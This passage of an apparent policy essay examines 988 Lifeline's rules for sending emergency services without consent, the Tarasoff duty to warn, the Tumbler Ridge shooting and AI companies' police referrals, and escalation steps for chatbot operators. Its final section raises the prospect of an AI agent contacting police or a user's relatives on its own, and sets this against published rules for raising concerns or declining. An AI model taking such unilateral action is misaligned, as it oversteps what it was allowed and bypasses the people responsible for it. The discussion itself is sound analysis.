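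988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), last revised in June 2024, applies to every centre in the network. The table lists the policy's steps beside what a counsellor might have done if Neil had rung at 1:15.

| Step | What the counsellor must do | With Neil at 1:15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | Ask everyone about recent thoughts of suicide and about any self-harm today | Find out whether he has already done something to himself |
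| Assess | Explore his desire to die, his intent, his capability and his "buffers", such as family | He has the desire, the intent and the means, and his sister may be a buffer |
| Engage | Build enough trust for him to help keep himself safe | Hear why he wants to die, and ask what has kept him alive until now |
| Use the least invasive intervention | Agree on the mildest measure that can keep him safe | Stay on the line while he puts the means out of reach and his sister drives over |
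| Send emergency services without consent | Do so only as a last resort, or if an attempt is under way | Send an ambulance if he refuses everything else and still means to die tonight |

Counsellors should ask about suicide within roughly five minutes on the phone or five to seven messages in a chat, according to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* (2024). Someone who has already taken an overdose may not have time for a long conversation first.

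The policy leaves counsellors to judge whether a risk is imminent and sets no limit in hours. The committee behind the first version feared that a fixed limit would lead counsellors to play down some risks, so it borrowed the phrase "close temporal connection" from Australia's aviation safety regulator. Its example of imminent risk was a woman who says she will end her life on her birthday later that week. The current guide adds "very short time frame", which makes it less clear that her risk would still count as imminent.

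An attempt is in progress once someone has done something that could be fatal or that they intend to be fatal. A person standing on a bridge is a harder case. Under the guide, counsellors first try to talk the person to safety before sending help.

The policy comes close to the exhaustion rule, under which milder steps must fail before a forceful one is allowed. Counsellors must try to calm the person and agree on something less invasive, and the form for reviewing dispatches has a box for having "exhausted all other intervention options". But if those efforts fail and the person is still at imminent risk, the counsellor must request emergency services even if the person refuses them.

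A supervisor must be available whenever the centre is open, and a colleague of the same rank doesn't count. Ideally the counsellor gets the supervisor's approval before an involuntary dispatch. A supervisor reviews every dispatch, including those the caller agreed to, preferably within 72 hours and with the counsellor present. They consider whether something milder would have worked and whether anyone asked about a psychiatric advance directive.

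Centres must also check that responders reached the person, and have a plan for when they did not. Responders neither saw nor transported nearly a third of the callers to whom one New York centre sent help.

The 2024 policy appears to be current, because the guide, the latest related text, still refers to it. The guide was updated in February 2025 and reviewed that May. 988 Lifeline scheduled the policy's next review for 27 May 2026.

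### Six rescues in thirty-three attempts

The first version of the policy responded to centres that had done too little. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) describes a study in which the psychologist Brian Mishara and colleagues listened silently to 2,611 calls in 2003 and 2004. In 33 calls, a suicide attempt was clearly under way.

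Helpers sent emergency services in six of the 33 cases. In eight more, the caller stopped the attempt or put the means away. In nine, the caller refused help and the helper accepted the refusal. In the other ten, the helper neither sent anyone nor tried to stop the attempt. One woman who had taken an overdose grew sleepy and incoherent over an hour. The helper told her to go to sleep and call back, and hung up when she no longer answered.

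Mishara's team had not expected to hear such calls. After two of them, the researchers proposed to their ethics committee that they break confidentiality and alert the emergency services themselves when a centre did not. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reports that they did so twice. The team first classified more than 180 calls as attempts, then kept only the 33 that left no reasonable doubt.

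All of these centres were accredited, and the main accreditation standard required them to intervene when a life was in danger. In a later survey, 99% of centres said they would send help to an unwilling caller at imminent risk. Centres' own accounts of how they handled calls were evidently unreliable.

Practice also differed widely between centres. In a 2007 sample of 42,242 calls to four centres, staff sent emergency services on 2.4% of calls overall, but the rate ranged from 0.5% at one centre (44 of 9,707 calls) to 8.5% at another (280 of 3,283). Differences in the callers or in what local services could offer may explain some of this nineteenfold gap. The rest would mean that a caller's chance of having emergency services sent depended on which centre answered. The network approved its first common policy in January 2008.

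### One call in fifty, or one in four

988's administrators have long said that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper by Vibrant's director of research, shows where the figure comes from. It covers 1,968,317 calls that a group of centres answered between late 2019 and 2023. The centres classed 66,209 of these as imminent-risk calls.

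| Outcome | Number | Share of all calls | Compared with imminent-risk calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency services sent with consent | 16,779 | 0.9% | 25.3% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 16,402 | 0.8% | 24.8% |
| Emergency services sent, person not found | about 5,580 | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| All dispatches | 38,759 | 2.0% | 58.5% |

The 2% figure is relevant to someone who wants to talk about a bad week. For someone who plans to die tonight, the relevant figure is in the last column, which shows about one involuntary dispatch for every four imminent-risk calls. If the line advertises only the 2%, it misleads the people most likely to be sent help without their consent.

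The last column is less reliable than it looks. Centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately and were not told to treat one as part of the other, so some dispatches may have followed calls that were never classed as imminent risk. Reporting was also voluntary, and the number of centres that reported fell from 92 to 20 over the period. The data do not separate police from paramedics, as CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* pointed out.

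KFF counts 15.8 million calls since 988 launched, so if the 0.8% rate has held, counsellors have sent emergency services without consent about 130,000 times. In about one in seven of the dispatches in Drapeau's data, responders could not find the person, although counsellors usually had a phone number to work from.

### What happens before a dispatch

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, looked more closely at 491 calls in which the helper judged the caller to be at imminent risk. In 2012, 132 helpers at eight centres filled in a form after each of these calls. A call could have more than one outcome.

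| What the helper reported | Share of 491 calls |
| --- | --- |
| Caller acted to reduce the danger, for example by making a safety plan | 43.6% |
| Caller agreed to a follow-up from the centre | 28.9% |
| Caller agreed to involve someone else | 25.5% |
| Caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% |
| Caller got rid of the means | 13.2% |
| Helper sent emergency services without the caller's agreement | 24.6% |

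On 39.1% of the calls, the danger eased enough that the helper saw no need for a rescue. A caller who meets the definition of imminent risk at the start of a conversation may therefore no longer meet it by the end. Automatically sending an ambulance as soon as somebody met the definition would have overridden many people whom talking could still help.

Helpers acted without the caller's consent on 18.2% of calls in which the caller engaged well with them, and on 53.7% of calls in which the caller did not. Good rapport may make acting without consent unnecessary, but people who are set on dying may also be harder to engage. Helpers acted without consent more often when callers were intoxicated than when they were sober (34.5% against 22.0%), which is relevant to Neil.

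Volunteers acted without consent on 42.7% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. The difference remained after Gould and colleagues accounted for variation between centres. Helpers who spent more hours a week on the phones acted without consent less often, but years of experience made no clear difference. Perhaps regular practice helps helpers stay calm enough to keep negotiating, although volunteers may also have had different callers.

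When an attempt was in progress, helpers sent emergency services on 76 of 99 calls, 47 times without the caller's agreement. That rate is far higher than Mishara's six in 33, and the policy may be part of the reason. But Mishara's team listened to the calls, while Gould and colleagues relied on forms that helpers filled out knowing researchers would read them.

### Does it save lives?

Nobody knows how many people who received an involuntary dispatch would have died without it. Comparing their death rate with that of other callers would not answer this, because counsellors send help to the people they consider most in danger. Those people could die at a higher rate even if every dispatch helped.

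Most research on crisis lines doesn't follow callers after the call ends. Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 publications on how effective these lines are and rated 80% of the studies at high risk of bias. Many had left out the callers at highest risk, who are most likely to face a dispatch. A newer review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), found that phone and text lines reduce distress and suicidal thoughts, but mainly in the short term. In *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, RAND noted that no study had yet shown that hotlines lower a community's suicide rate, though it thought emergency crews may save some callers.

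Evaluators have followed up with callers in general. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) treats callers' perceptions of their care as one measure of whether the line works. In an earlier study that Spahn and colleagues summarise, centres rang suicidal callers again after the first call, and 79% of the 550 people interviewed said that this had stopped them from killing themselves. The result is encouraging for follow-up calls, which people can decline, but it isn't evidence about callers who found police at their door. Those callers may also be the least willing to talk to researchers.

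Better evidence on coercion comes from psychiatry. In the OCTET trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2013, Tom Burns and colleagues randomly assigned 336 patients with psychosis who were leaving English hospitals after compulsory treatment. One group went onto community treatment orders, under which doctors can recall a patient to hospital. The other went on supervised leave, which was usually brief. The typical patient spent 183 days under compulsion in the first group and eight in the second, yet 36% of each group were readmitted within a year.

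Months of extra compulsion therefore did not measurably reduce admissions, although the confidence interval allows for a difference of about a quarter in either direction. OCTET is a reason not to assume that a more coercive step will work better. It does not show whether a counsellor should send an ambulance to someone who has taken an overdose, because it tested long-term supervision and all its participants began under some compulsion.

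A trial that withheld ambulances at random would be indefensible, but a trial could randomise when each centre adopts a new practice. Hoffberg and colleagues describe one in which American centres received suicide-intervention training at staggered, randomly chosen times. Callers who reached a trained counsellor had about 1.7 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call. SAMHSA could introduce mobile crisis teams, which send mental health workers instead of police, in the same way, and link the records to later deaths and hospital visits.

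### Do people stay away?

Fear of a forced rescue could lead to deaths by keeping people from calling. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most U.S. Adults Remain Unaware of 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2023) reports that in April 2023, 41% of American adults said they might worry about 988 sending law enforcement, and 40% about being forced into hospital. In June 2026, Ipsos' *Americans overwhelmingly support 988 Lifeline funding* (2026) put concern about law enforcement at 52%. The rise is uncertain because the surveys may have worded the question differently, but the worry has clearly persisted as more people have heard of the line.

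People who worry about contacting 988 may still do so. In the 2023 poll, 72% of people said they would be at least somewhat likely to contact 988 if they or someone they knew needed help (The Pew Charitable Trusts, *Topline & Methodology*, 2023). In the Ipsos poll, LGBTQ+ people were more worried about police than others (69% against 49%), yet they were about twice as likely to have contacted the line (11% against 5%). They may need it more, and might have contacted it even more without that fear. YouGov's *Few Americans know about 988 suicide lifeline* found such concerns more common among people with worse mental health, who are the people the line most needs to reach. In the same poll, 35% of people thought police should be sent.

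Whether involuntary dispatch saves lives overall depends on how many people it deters from calling, as an example with invented numbers shows. At the rate in Drapeau's data, 1,000 involuntary dispatches go with about 120,000 calls. Suppose one dispatch in 100 saves a life, so that ten lives are saved. Suppose also that fear of dispatch keeps away a tenth of the people who would otherwise have called, about 13,300, and that talking to a counsellor would have saved one in 1,000 of them. The policy would then lose about 13 lives to save ten. If fear kept away only one in 50, it would lose two or three. No survey has measured any of the assumed rates, so neither side of the dispute can cite data on whether the policy saves more lives than it loses.

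### The case for abolition and the reply

Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by and for transgender people, wants crisis lines to stop intervening without consent. It helped fund *The Problem with 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues), which drew on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises.

Their first objection is that an unwanted dispatch can end in violence, forced hospitalisation or lasting distress. They argue that Black, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people are in particular danger. They also object to secrecy. 988 advertises itself as private and confidential, but its advertisements don't mention that counsellors can send police, and Leigh and colleagues made freedom-of-information requests for dispatch data with little success. Finally, only centres that accept the policy can join the network and share its funding, so hotlines that promise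 never to send anyone risk being crowded out.

The interviews show that serious harm happens, but not how often. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part, and people who died because no one intervened could not be interviewed.

In a 2024 statement on why counsellors sometimes involve the police, 988 Lifeline's administrators acknowledge that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous and may deter people from seeking help again. They also acknowledge that a police response has "questionable efficacy" for preventing suicide, and that ambulance and hospital bills can add to the money troubles behind some crises. Under the 2024 policy, centres must look for alternatives to police, and counsellors must learn about these dangers.

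Crisis lines keep involuntary dispatch for three reasons. Suicidal people are usually ambivalent, and someone who contacts a suicide prevention line probably has some wish to live. Distress narrows a person's thinking until they cannot see alternatives to suicide. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgement further.

Gould and colleagues' forms allow a rough check of these reasons. Helpers rated only 33.4% of imminent-risk callers as at least moderately ambivalent about dying, and 44.8% as having little or no ambivalence. They described 23.6% as intoxicated and 7.9% as out of touch with reality. Helpers could not always tell, and an hour on the phone may not reveal a hidden wish to live. Still, for most of these callers, nothing besides suicidal distress was known to be impairing their judgement, so the case for overriding them would have to rest on the effects of that distress.

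That is a general claim about suicidal people, and the policy does not require counsellors to check whether it is true of the person on the line. They may act when someone is "unwilling and/or unable" to secure their own safety. Unwillingness, unlike inability, does not suggest a lack of capacity, so on this point the policy is hard paternalism, even though its defenders justify it on soft paternalist grounds.

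The argument from ambivalence has another weakness. A call to 988 shows that the caller wants to talk, but it can count as accepting a possible police visit only if the caller knew the police might come. The administrators' own argument therefore gives them a reason to disclose that possibility prominently.

Abolishing involuntary dispatch is hardest to defend in the case of the woman who fell unconscious while Mishara's team listened, because she could no longer consent, refuse or change her mind. Drapeau similarly told CBS News that someone injured in an attempt during a call needs a response. The case for involuntary dispatch is much weaker when a caller has taken no action, speaks coherently and refuses help. A line could keep involuntary medical help for attempts in progress and for people who clearly lack capacity, send mental health workers instead of police wherever it can, and tell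 callers about both rules at the start. This compromise would satisfy neither side, but it would limit force to the cases where it is easiest to justify.

### What a chatbot can borrow

The lower half of the 988 ladder requires only conversation, so an operator can copy most of it. The question about self-harm today is especially useful, because a chatbot may learn that Neil wants to die without learning that he has already acted. But a chatbot needs a reason to ask about suicide, such as Neil's message at 12:40. Counsellors at 988 can ask everyone because everyone who contacts them has chosen a crisis line. If a chatbot asked everyone with a question about vodka, it would be intrusive and users would soon ignore it.

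The upper half of the ladder depends on finding the person. 988 counsellors cannot see a caller's exact location, though in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to trace it. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), from the US government's audit office, explains that the network routes calls by approximate location, texts by area code and chats by whatever postal code the person types in. A chatbot conversation is most like a 988 chat. An operator may have a billing address or an approximate location from the internet connection, but either could be wrong. Sending police to an old address would frighten strangers while Neil was dying somewhere else.

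A chatbot that cannot send help must therefore never suggest that help is on its way, because Neil might unlock the door and wait for it. The chatbot should tell him plainly that nobody is coming unless he or someone else calls, then work on getting that call made. It can ask for his consent to the most useful version of this step, which is to ring the emergency number himself, give his address and keep the chat open. If he asks whether a crisis line could send the police, the chatbot should say that it could but rarely does, and that the chance is much higher for someone who plans to die tonight and won't agree to anything else. People who ring will know what they are agreeing to. Some will decide not to, and the chatbot can suggest that they contact a friend or relative instead.

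A chatbot can also check that help has arrived, but less reliably than a crisis line can. A 988 centre can ring the ambulance service to find out whether the crew reached the caller, while a chatbot has to rely on the user. It should ask who has arrived and whether that person can type a line or two, and it shouldn't assume that help has come if the user stops replying.

Crisis lines' supervision rules apply almost unchanged to the AI operator's staff. A senior staff member should be on duty at all hours, and every intrusive step should be reviewed within days, including those that seemed to go well. Using a single model would also remove the variation in how callers are treated between centres and between volunteers and paid staff, but a fault in it would affect every user at once.

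Operators should also review conversations in which nobody sent help. The 988 policy requires supervisors to examine only the cases in which someone did, but Mishara's team found the worst failures in calls where nobody had, and found them only because researchers were listening. If an operator already stores its conversations, trained reviewers could read a random sample of those that its classifier flagged but its staff never saw, with users' permission and with names removed. The operator could then publish how often the model missed somebody in danger.

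## Reporting threats against other people to the police

A user's autonomy does not include decisions about another person's life, so an operator can report a threat against someone else without arguing that the report is for the user's own good. A crisis line has to make that argument when it sends police to a caller who doesn't want them.

The user still has a claim to privacy and fair treatment, which matters most if the operator has misread him. Many people who write that they could kill their brother are angry, drunk or joking. A report exposes what they wrote in private and may get them arrested for something they were never going to do. So the operator has to decide how sure it must be before reporting and how long it can safely wait.

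### What therapists owe a stranger

This problem arose for therapists long before it arose for chatbots. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California considered a patient's killing of Tatiana Tarasoff. Two months before the killing, in August 1969, the patient told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he would kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tarasoff. The psychologist and two colleagues decided that he should be committed for observation and asked the campus police to detain him.

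Officers detained the patient, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry then asked for the psychologist's letter back, ordered his notes destroyed, and blocked any further attempt to detain the patient. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October the patient killed her.

That was her parents' account, and the court held that they could sue if it was true. Under the ruling, a therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone else, or who should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That could mean warning the victim, notifying the police, or doing whatever else is reasonably necessary, so the duty is broader than its common name, "duty to warn", suggests. Notifying the police isn't always enough, since these therapists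 had done that and the parents could still sue over the failure to warn.

Professional associations had objected that therapists are wrong more often than right when they predict violence. The court answered that therapists need only use ordinary professional skill, and that a judgment that looks wrong in hindsight doesn't prove negligence. It had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. But a warning doesn't lock anyone up, so it can rest on weaker evidence, and the court accepted some unnecessary warnings in order to save lives. By the same reasoning, an operator should need stronger evidence for the steps on an escalation ladder that affect the user more.

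The judges also said that therapists should not routinely report threats, because patients make many and carry out few. When disclosure is necessary, they said, the therapist should make it discreetly and protect the patient's privacy as far as the danger allows.

### Why the duty may not reach an AI company

Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control what someone else does or to warn those that person might hurt. The court in *Tarasoff* relied on an exception for special relationships, such as the one between a therapist and a patient. It is unclear whether a chatbot's operator has such a relationship with its users. Nobody at the company has met Neil or agreed to treat him, and its staff don't belong to a profession whose ordinary skill could set the standard of care. But the company invites him to confide, stores what he writes, scans it for signs of danger and can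 end his access.

Lawfare has argued that a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* could extend to AI companies, but that the nature of a company's relationship with its users must limit it. One possible limit comes from Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed with the result in *Tarasoff* only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He rejected liability for failing to predict one. Under his rule, a company would have a duty once its staff had read a conversation and judged the user dangerous, but not if its software had missed the threat. This would be fairer to the company, but would also give it a reason to review fewer conversations.

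### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account. According to a lawsuit, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI staff reviewed the account for violations of the usage policies and for a possible referral to the police, then closed it without telling anyone outside the company.

Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in and around the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The victims were the shooter's mother and stepbrother, five children and a teacher (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The shooter then died by suicide. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but it discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

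O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the case did not meet the threshold for a referral because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

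O'Leary's letter describes a change in what OpenAI counts as evidence, but the test is much the same. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the earlier threshold as "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", and the company still looks for an "imminent and credible" risk. Its criteria now recognise that a user may be about to attack someone without ever mentioning a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered it today.

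OpenAI also promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts for Canadian police, refer people to local help, get better at detecting people who return after a ban, and periodically check the thresholds its automated systems use.

In the letter, O'Leary dated OpenAI's work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier, so the company had probably begun it before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use by then, rechecking the closed account could have led to a police report before the attack. O'Leary did not mention a recheck. An operator that lowers its reporting threshold should apply the new one to accounts it recently closed for violence.

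The case also shows a problem with waiting for a threat to become imminent. Waiting makes sense if the operator can still see the danger grow, but once it closes the account, it can no longer see what the user is doing. The ban stopped the user from planning violence with that account, but it didn't protect the people at the school. When staff close an account over violence, they should also decide who, if anyone, will monitor the user afterwards.

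Nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. By OpenAI's account, the police would have received a disturbing conversation that contained no concrete plan. The campus officers in *Tarasoff* had more than that and still let the man go. But police can find out things an operator can't, such as whether there are guns in the house and whether anybody else has complained.

### The lawsuits

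A first claim reached the British Columbia Supreme Court in March 2026, alleging that OpenAI had specific knowledge that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass-casualty attack (Fortune, 2026). Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco in April, and the province of British Columbia joined in September. The province alleged that OpenAI's leaders had rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If that is true, the case resembles *Tarasoff* more closely than OpenAI's letter suggests, because in *Tarasoff* too a superior overruled the person who had seen the danger.

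OpenAI has filed dozens of motions asking the American court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). One argument is that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That might answer claims about what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter. It is harder to see how it would excuse a failure to call the police, which is people's decision about how to use information they already have.

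The courts will probably deal with this repeatedly. By September 2026, NPR had counted more than 30 earlier lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI tried and failed to keep the shooter's chat records sealed, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Outsiders may therefore be able to judge what the reviewers saw in June 2025.

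### Two referrals a day

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That is a little more than two a day, or roughly one for every 4.5 million of the weekly users it had in February. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by place or outcome. So readers can't tell from the total whether the threshold for referral has moved or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

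Anthropic has published no comparable count that its critics could find, but three of its referrals have reached the press.

| Where, in 2026 | What the user reportedly wrote | What happened | The user's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco, August | He had bought an AR-15 rifle and was targeting Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic told the police and banned him; no arrest by 4 September | He was joking |
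| Florida, September | She would "shoot up" the sheriff's office; a day later, that she had a new gun | Deputies arrested her at home; she faces a felony charge | She uses AI like a diary |
| South Korea, November | He would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Police searched his home and found no explosives; no charge so far | He was angry at Claude's answers and swearing as a joke |

*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the Florida case moved up the escalation ladder. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and they were severe enough to go to a human review team. That team, not Claude, decided to report them to the police.

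In all three cases, the response was too slow to stop an imminent attack. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the San Francisco man wrote on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic called the police at nine the following Tuesday. A spokesperson for Anthropic called this "our safeguards process working as intended". In the Korean case, *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic alerted the FBI immediately. The FBI then had to ask the Korean police for help, and the Korean police had to trace the man's internet address. Officers reached his door eight days after the threat. A direct contact in each country, like the one OpenAI promised Canada, could reduce that delay.

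Anthropic also handled the evidence differently from case to case. It gave the FBI the Korean man's messages but, citing internal policy, refused to show San Francisco police the messages it had reported, according to The American Prospect. Withholding them protects the user's privacy, and the court in *Tarasoff* called for discretion. But officers can't tell whether the man was joking without reading the messages, so they have to rely on the company's judgment.

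That is more troubling when the company is also the alleged target, as Anthropic was in two of the three cases. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". The danger to its staff is real. Days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But people who feel threatened find it hard to judge a threat calmly, so an outside specialist should check these cases when there is time.

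Three cases that made the news can't show how often Anthropic is right, because reporters are more likely to hear about an arrest or a police search than about a visit that led to no further action.

### The case for reporting sooner, and its price

ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors in the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies with five requests. They want chatbots to withhold information that helps people commit gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun. They also want a chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" if a user shows an interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent, and the user shouldn't be able to undo it by calling the conversation role play.

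Human reviewers should read high-risk conversations about guns and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. Companies should also publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them. The prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. OpenAI does notify the police of imminent and credible risks, but it does so voluntarily and could change this practice.

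The best argument for reporting sooner is the size of the harm. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, and a number of embarrassing police visits seem minor by comparison. Waiting for a date and a target is also unreasonable, because someone hiding a plan would be careful to leave those out.

But attackers are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags harmless people, and a false report is hard to take back. A user can appeal to OpenAI against a ban, but the police will still know what they read in a report. An operator that means to ask for a safety check may also, in effect, be making a criminal accusation. In Florida, the sheriff's deputies treated the messages themselves as a crime, under a law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting. Korean police were still working out whether a man can be charged for threats he made only to a chatbot.

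The police visit can endanger people. In Korea, a tactical unit stood by while officers searched the flat. Officers who expect a man with a rifle will probably arrive armed and tense, and other people may live at the address.

Reporting threats to the police also makes users less candid. The Florida woman reportedly treated Claude as a diary, and others who do the same will have read about her arrest. As with crisis lines, nobody has measured how many people keep quiet because they fear the police. For violence, that fear may silence the people whom reporting is most meant to catch. Somebody who is seriously planning an attack has the strongest reason to stop writing to a monitored chatbot, and can run a freely available model on his own computer instead, while angry or careless people will keep using the chatbot.

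On balance, OpenAI was right to stop requiring a complete plan before reporting a user to the police. A user who has a weapon, keeps returning to the idea of killing and has begun to prepare is worth reporting even if he never gives a date. A single furious sentence about a brother usually doesn't justify a report. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two and need a milder response.

### Between a ban and a police report

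OpenAI's ladder in June 2025 went from closing an account to calling the police, at least for an adult user. Several others could fit between those two steps. Suppose Neil has written three times this week that his brother deserves to die, but has not said he will do anything.

| Step | What it could achieve | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse help with weapons but keep talking | The chatbot can ask what happened between them and whether Neil has thought about acting on it | A badly built chatbot may feed his anger |
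| Pause the account instead of closing it | Reviewers gain time, and Neil has less reason to open a second account | He loses the conversation while he is angry |
| Ask an outside specialist, without giving his name | Someone with experience of violent threats checks the reviewers' judgement | It may take days |
| Tell a contact he has chosen, or a teenager's parent | Someone who knows him can find out how serious he is | The contact may be in danger too |
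| Ask for a mental health crisis team | He gets help without facing a criminal investigation | Few teams can safely visit someone who is armed |
| Warn his brother | The brother can stay away from him | The operator may not know how to reach him, and a mistaken warning could end the relationship |
| Send the police a report marked as not urgent | They can compare it with what they already know | He may acquire a police record for words alone |

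These steps are not in a strict order. Warning the brother reveals Neil's words to only one person, but Neil may care most about his brother's opinion. A crisis team is gentler than armed officers, but it still brings strangers to his door.

OpenAI has built a few of these steps. Since July 2026, it has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for violence. The Tumbler Ridge shooter may have been 17 in June 2025, but OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until that autumn. An alert might have helped, but the shooter's mother was later among the dead, so an operator has to consider whether notifying a parent would put them at risk. Adults have no equivalent, since Trusted Contact responds to talk of suicide and would not alert the sister Neil named about his threats to his brother. OpenAI could let users opt in separately to alerts about violence,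 and some people with a history of rage might well do so when calm.

In its October announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if the conversation shows that someone is fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. When recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused. It will also give everyone fewer details about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. This last rule limits what historians can learn from ChatGPT, but enforcing it doesn't require anyone to read their messages.

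Ending the chat is harder to defend as a way of protecting people. It stops ChatGPT from encouraging or helping an attacker, but it also stops any attempt to calm him down, and OpenAI had told Canada in February that its models should emphasise de-escalation. If Neil is fixated on his brother, ChatGPT could refuse to discuss knives but keep asking about the quarrel. That would restrict him less and give the operator a better idea of the danger. The chatbot should end the conversation only if its own replies are making things worse, and it should leave him with a number to ring. Before ending chats routinely, OpenAI could test whether users it cuts off come back calmer, open new accounts or never return.

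The same goes for the prosecutors' irreversible crisis protocol. Irreversibility makes sense when the software refuses to explain how to build a gun, because calling the request fiction doesn't make the instructions any safer. But a novelist whom the software has misread should be able to have a person correct the mistake.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how it decides what to report. In April it described its review process and wrote that it assesses the most serious cases using "structured criteria", but did not publish them. Publishing the criteria in full would help people evade them, but OpenAI could give worked examples of cases it did and didn't report. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is supposed to contain anonymised examples and data on the second half of 2026.

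Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows but does not require the company to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The quoted wording is broad enough to cover damage to buildings, and it does not require the harm to be imminent. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies do not specify who makes the decision, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that reviewers decide not to report.

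Neither company has published how often it is wrong. A count of referrals alone is as poor a guide here as California's count of crisis referrals. For each referral, the operator could ask the police what they found, then publish how many people had a weapon or had taken steps towards an attack, how many posed no danger, how many faced charges, and whether anybody got hurt during a visit. It should also publish the time from the message to the report, which in San Francisco was more than three days.

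Missed cases are harder to count because an operator will rarely hear about an ordinary assault by someone it had banned. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account because the shooter's name was in the news. The random audit suggested for suicidal conversations would work here too, with outside specialists rereading accounts that staff closed for violence but did not report.

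## What an AI agent may do on its own

At OpenAI and Anthropic, employees decide whether to report a user to the police. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser, could contact the police or a relative of the user without them. Both companies have published rules on such actions.

### The rules for Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic trains Claude on a document about the character and conduct it intends the model to have. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), lists four ways for Claude to disagree with the people it works for. Claude can raise the concern in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation, or decline to take part. It doesn't have to use these in order, but they run roughly from least to most disruptive.

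OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has no single list, but similar responses appear in several places.

| Response | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice a concern | Raise it in the conversation, then respect the decision of whoever is in charge | Point out the danger without assuming the user means harm |
| Propose an alternative | Suggest another way to reach the goal | Prefer methods that have few side effects and are easy to undo |
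| Ask for authorisation | Seek approval, above all just before a destructive step | Ask for confirmation before an action that could do significant harm |
| Decline | Refuse openly, with or without reasons | Refuse openly |
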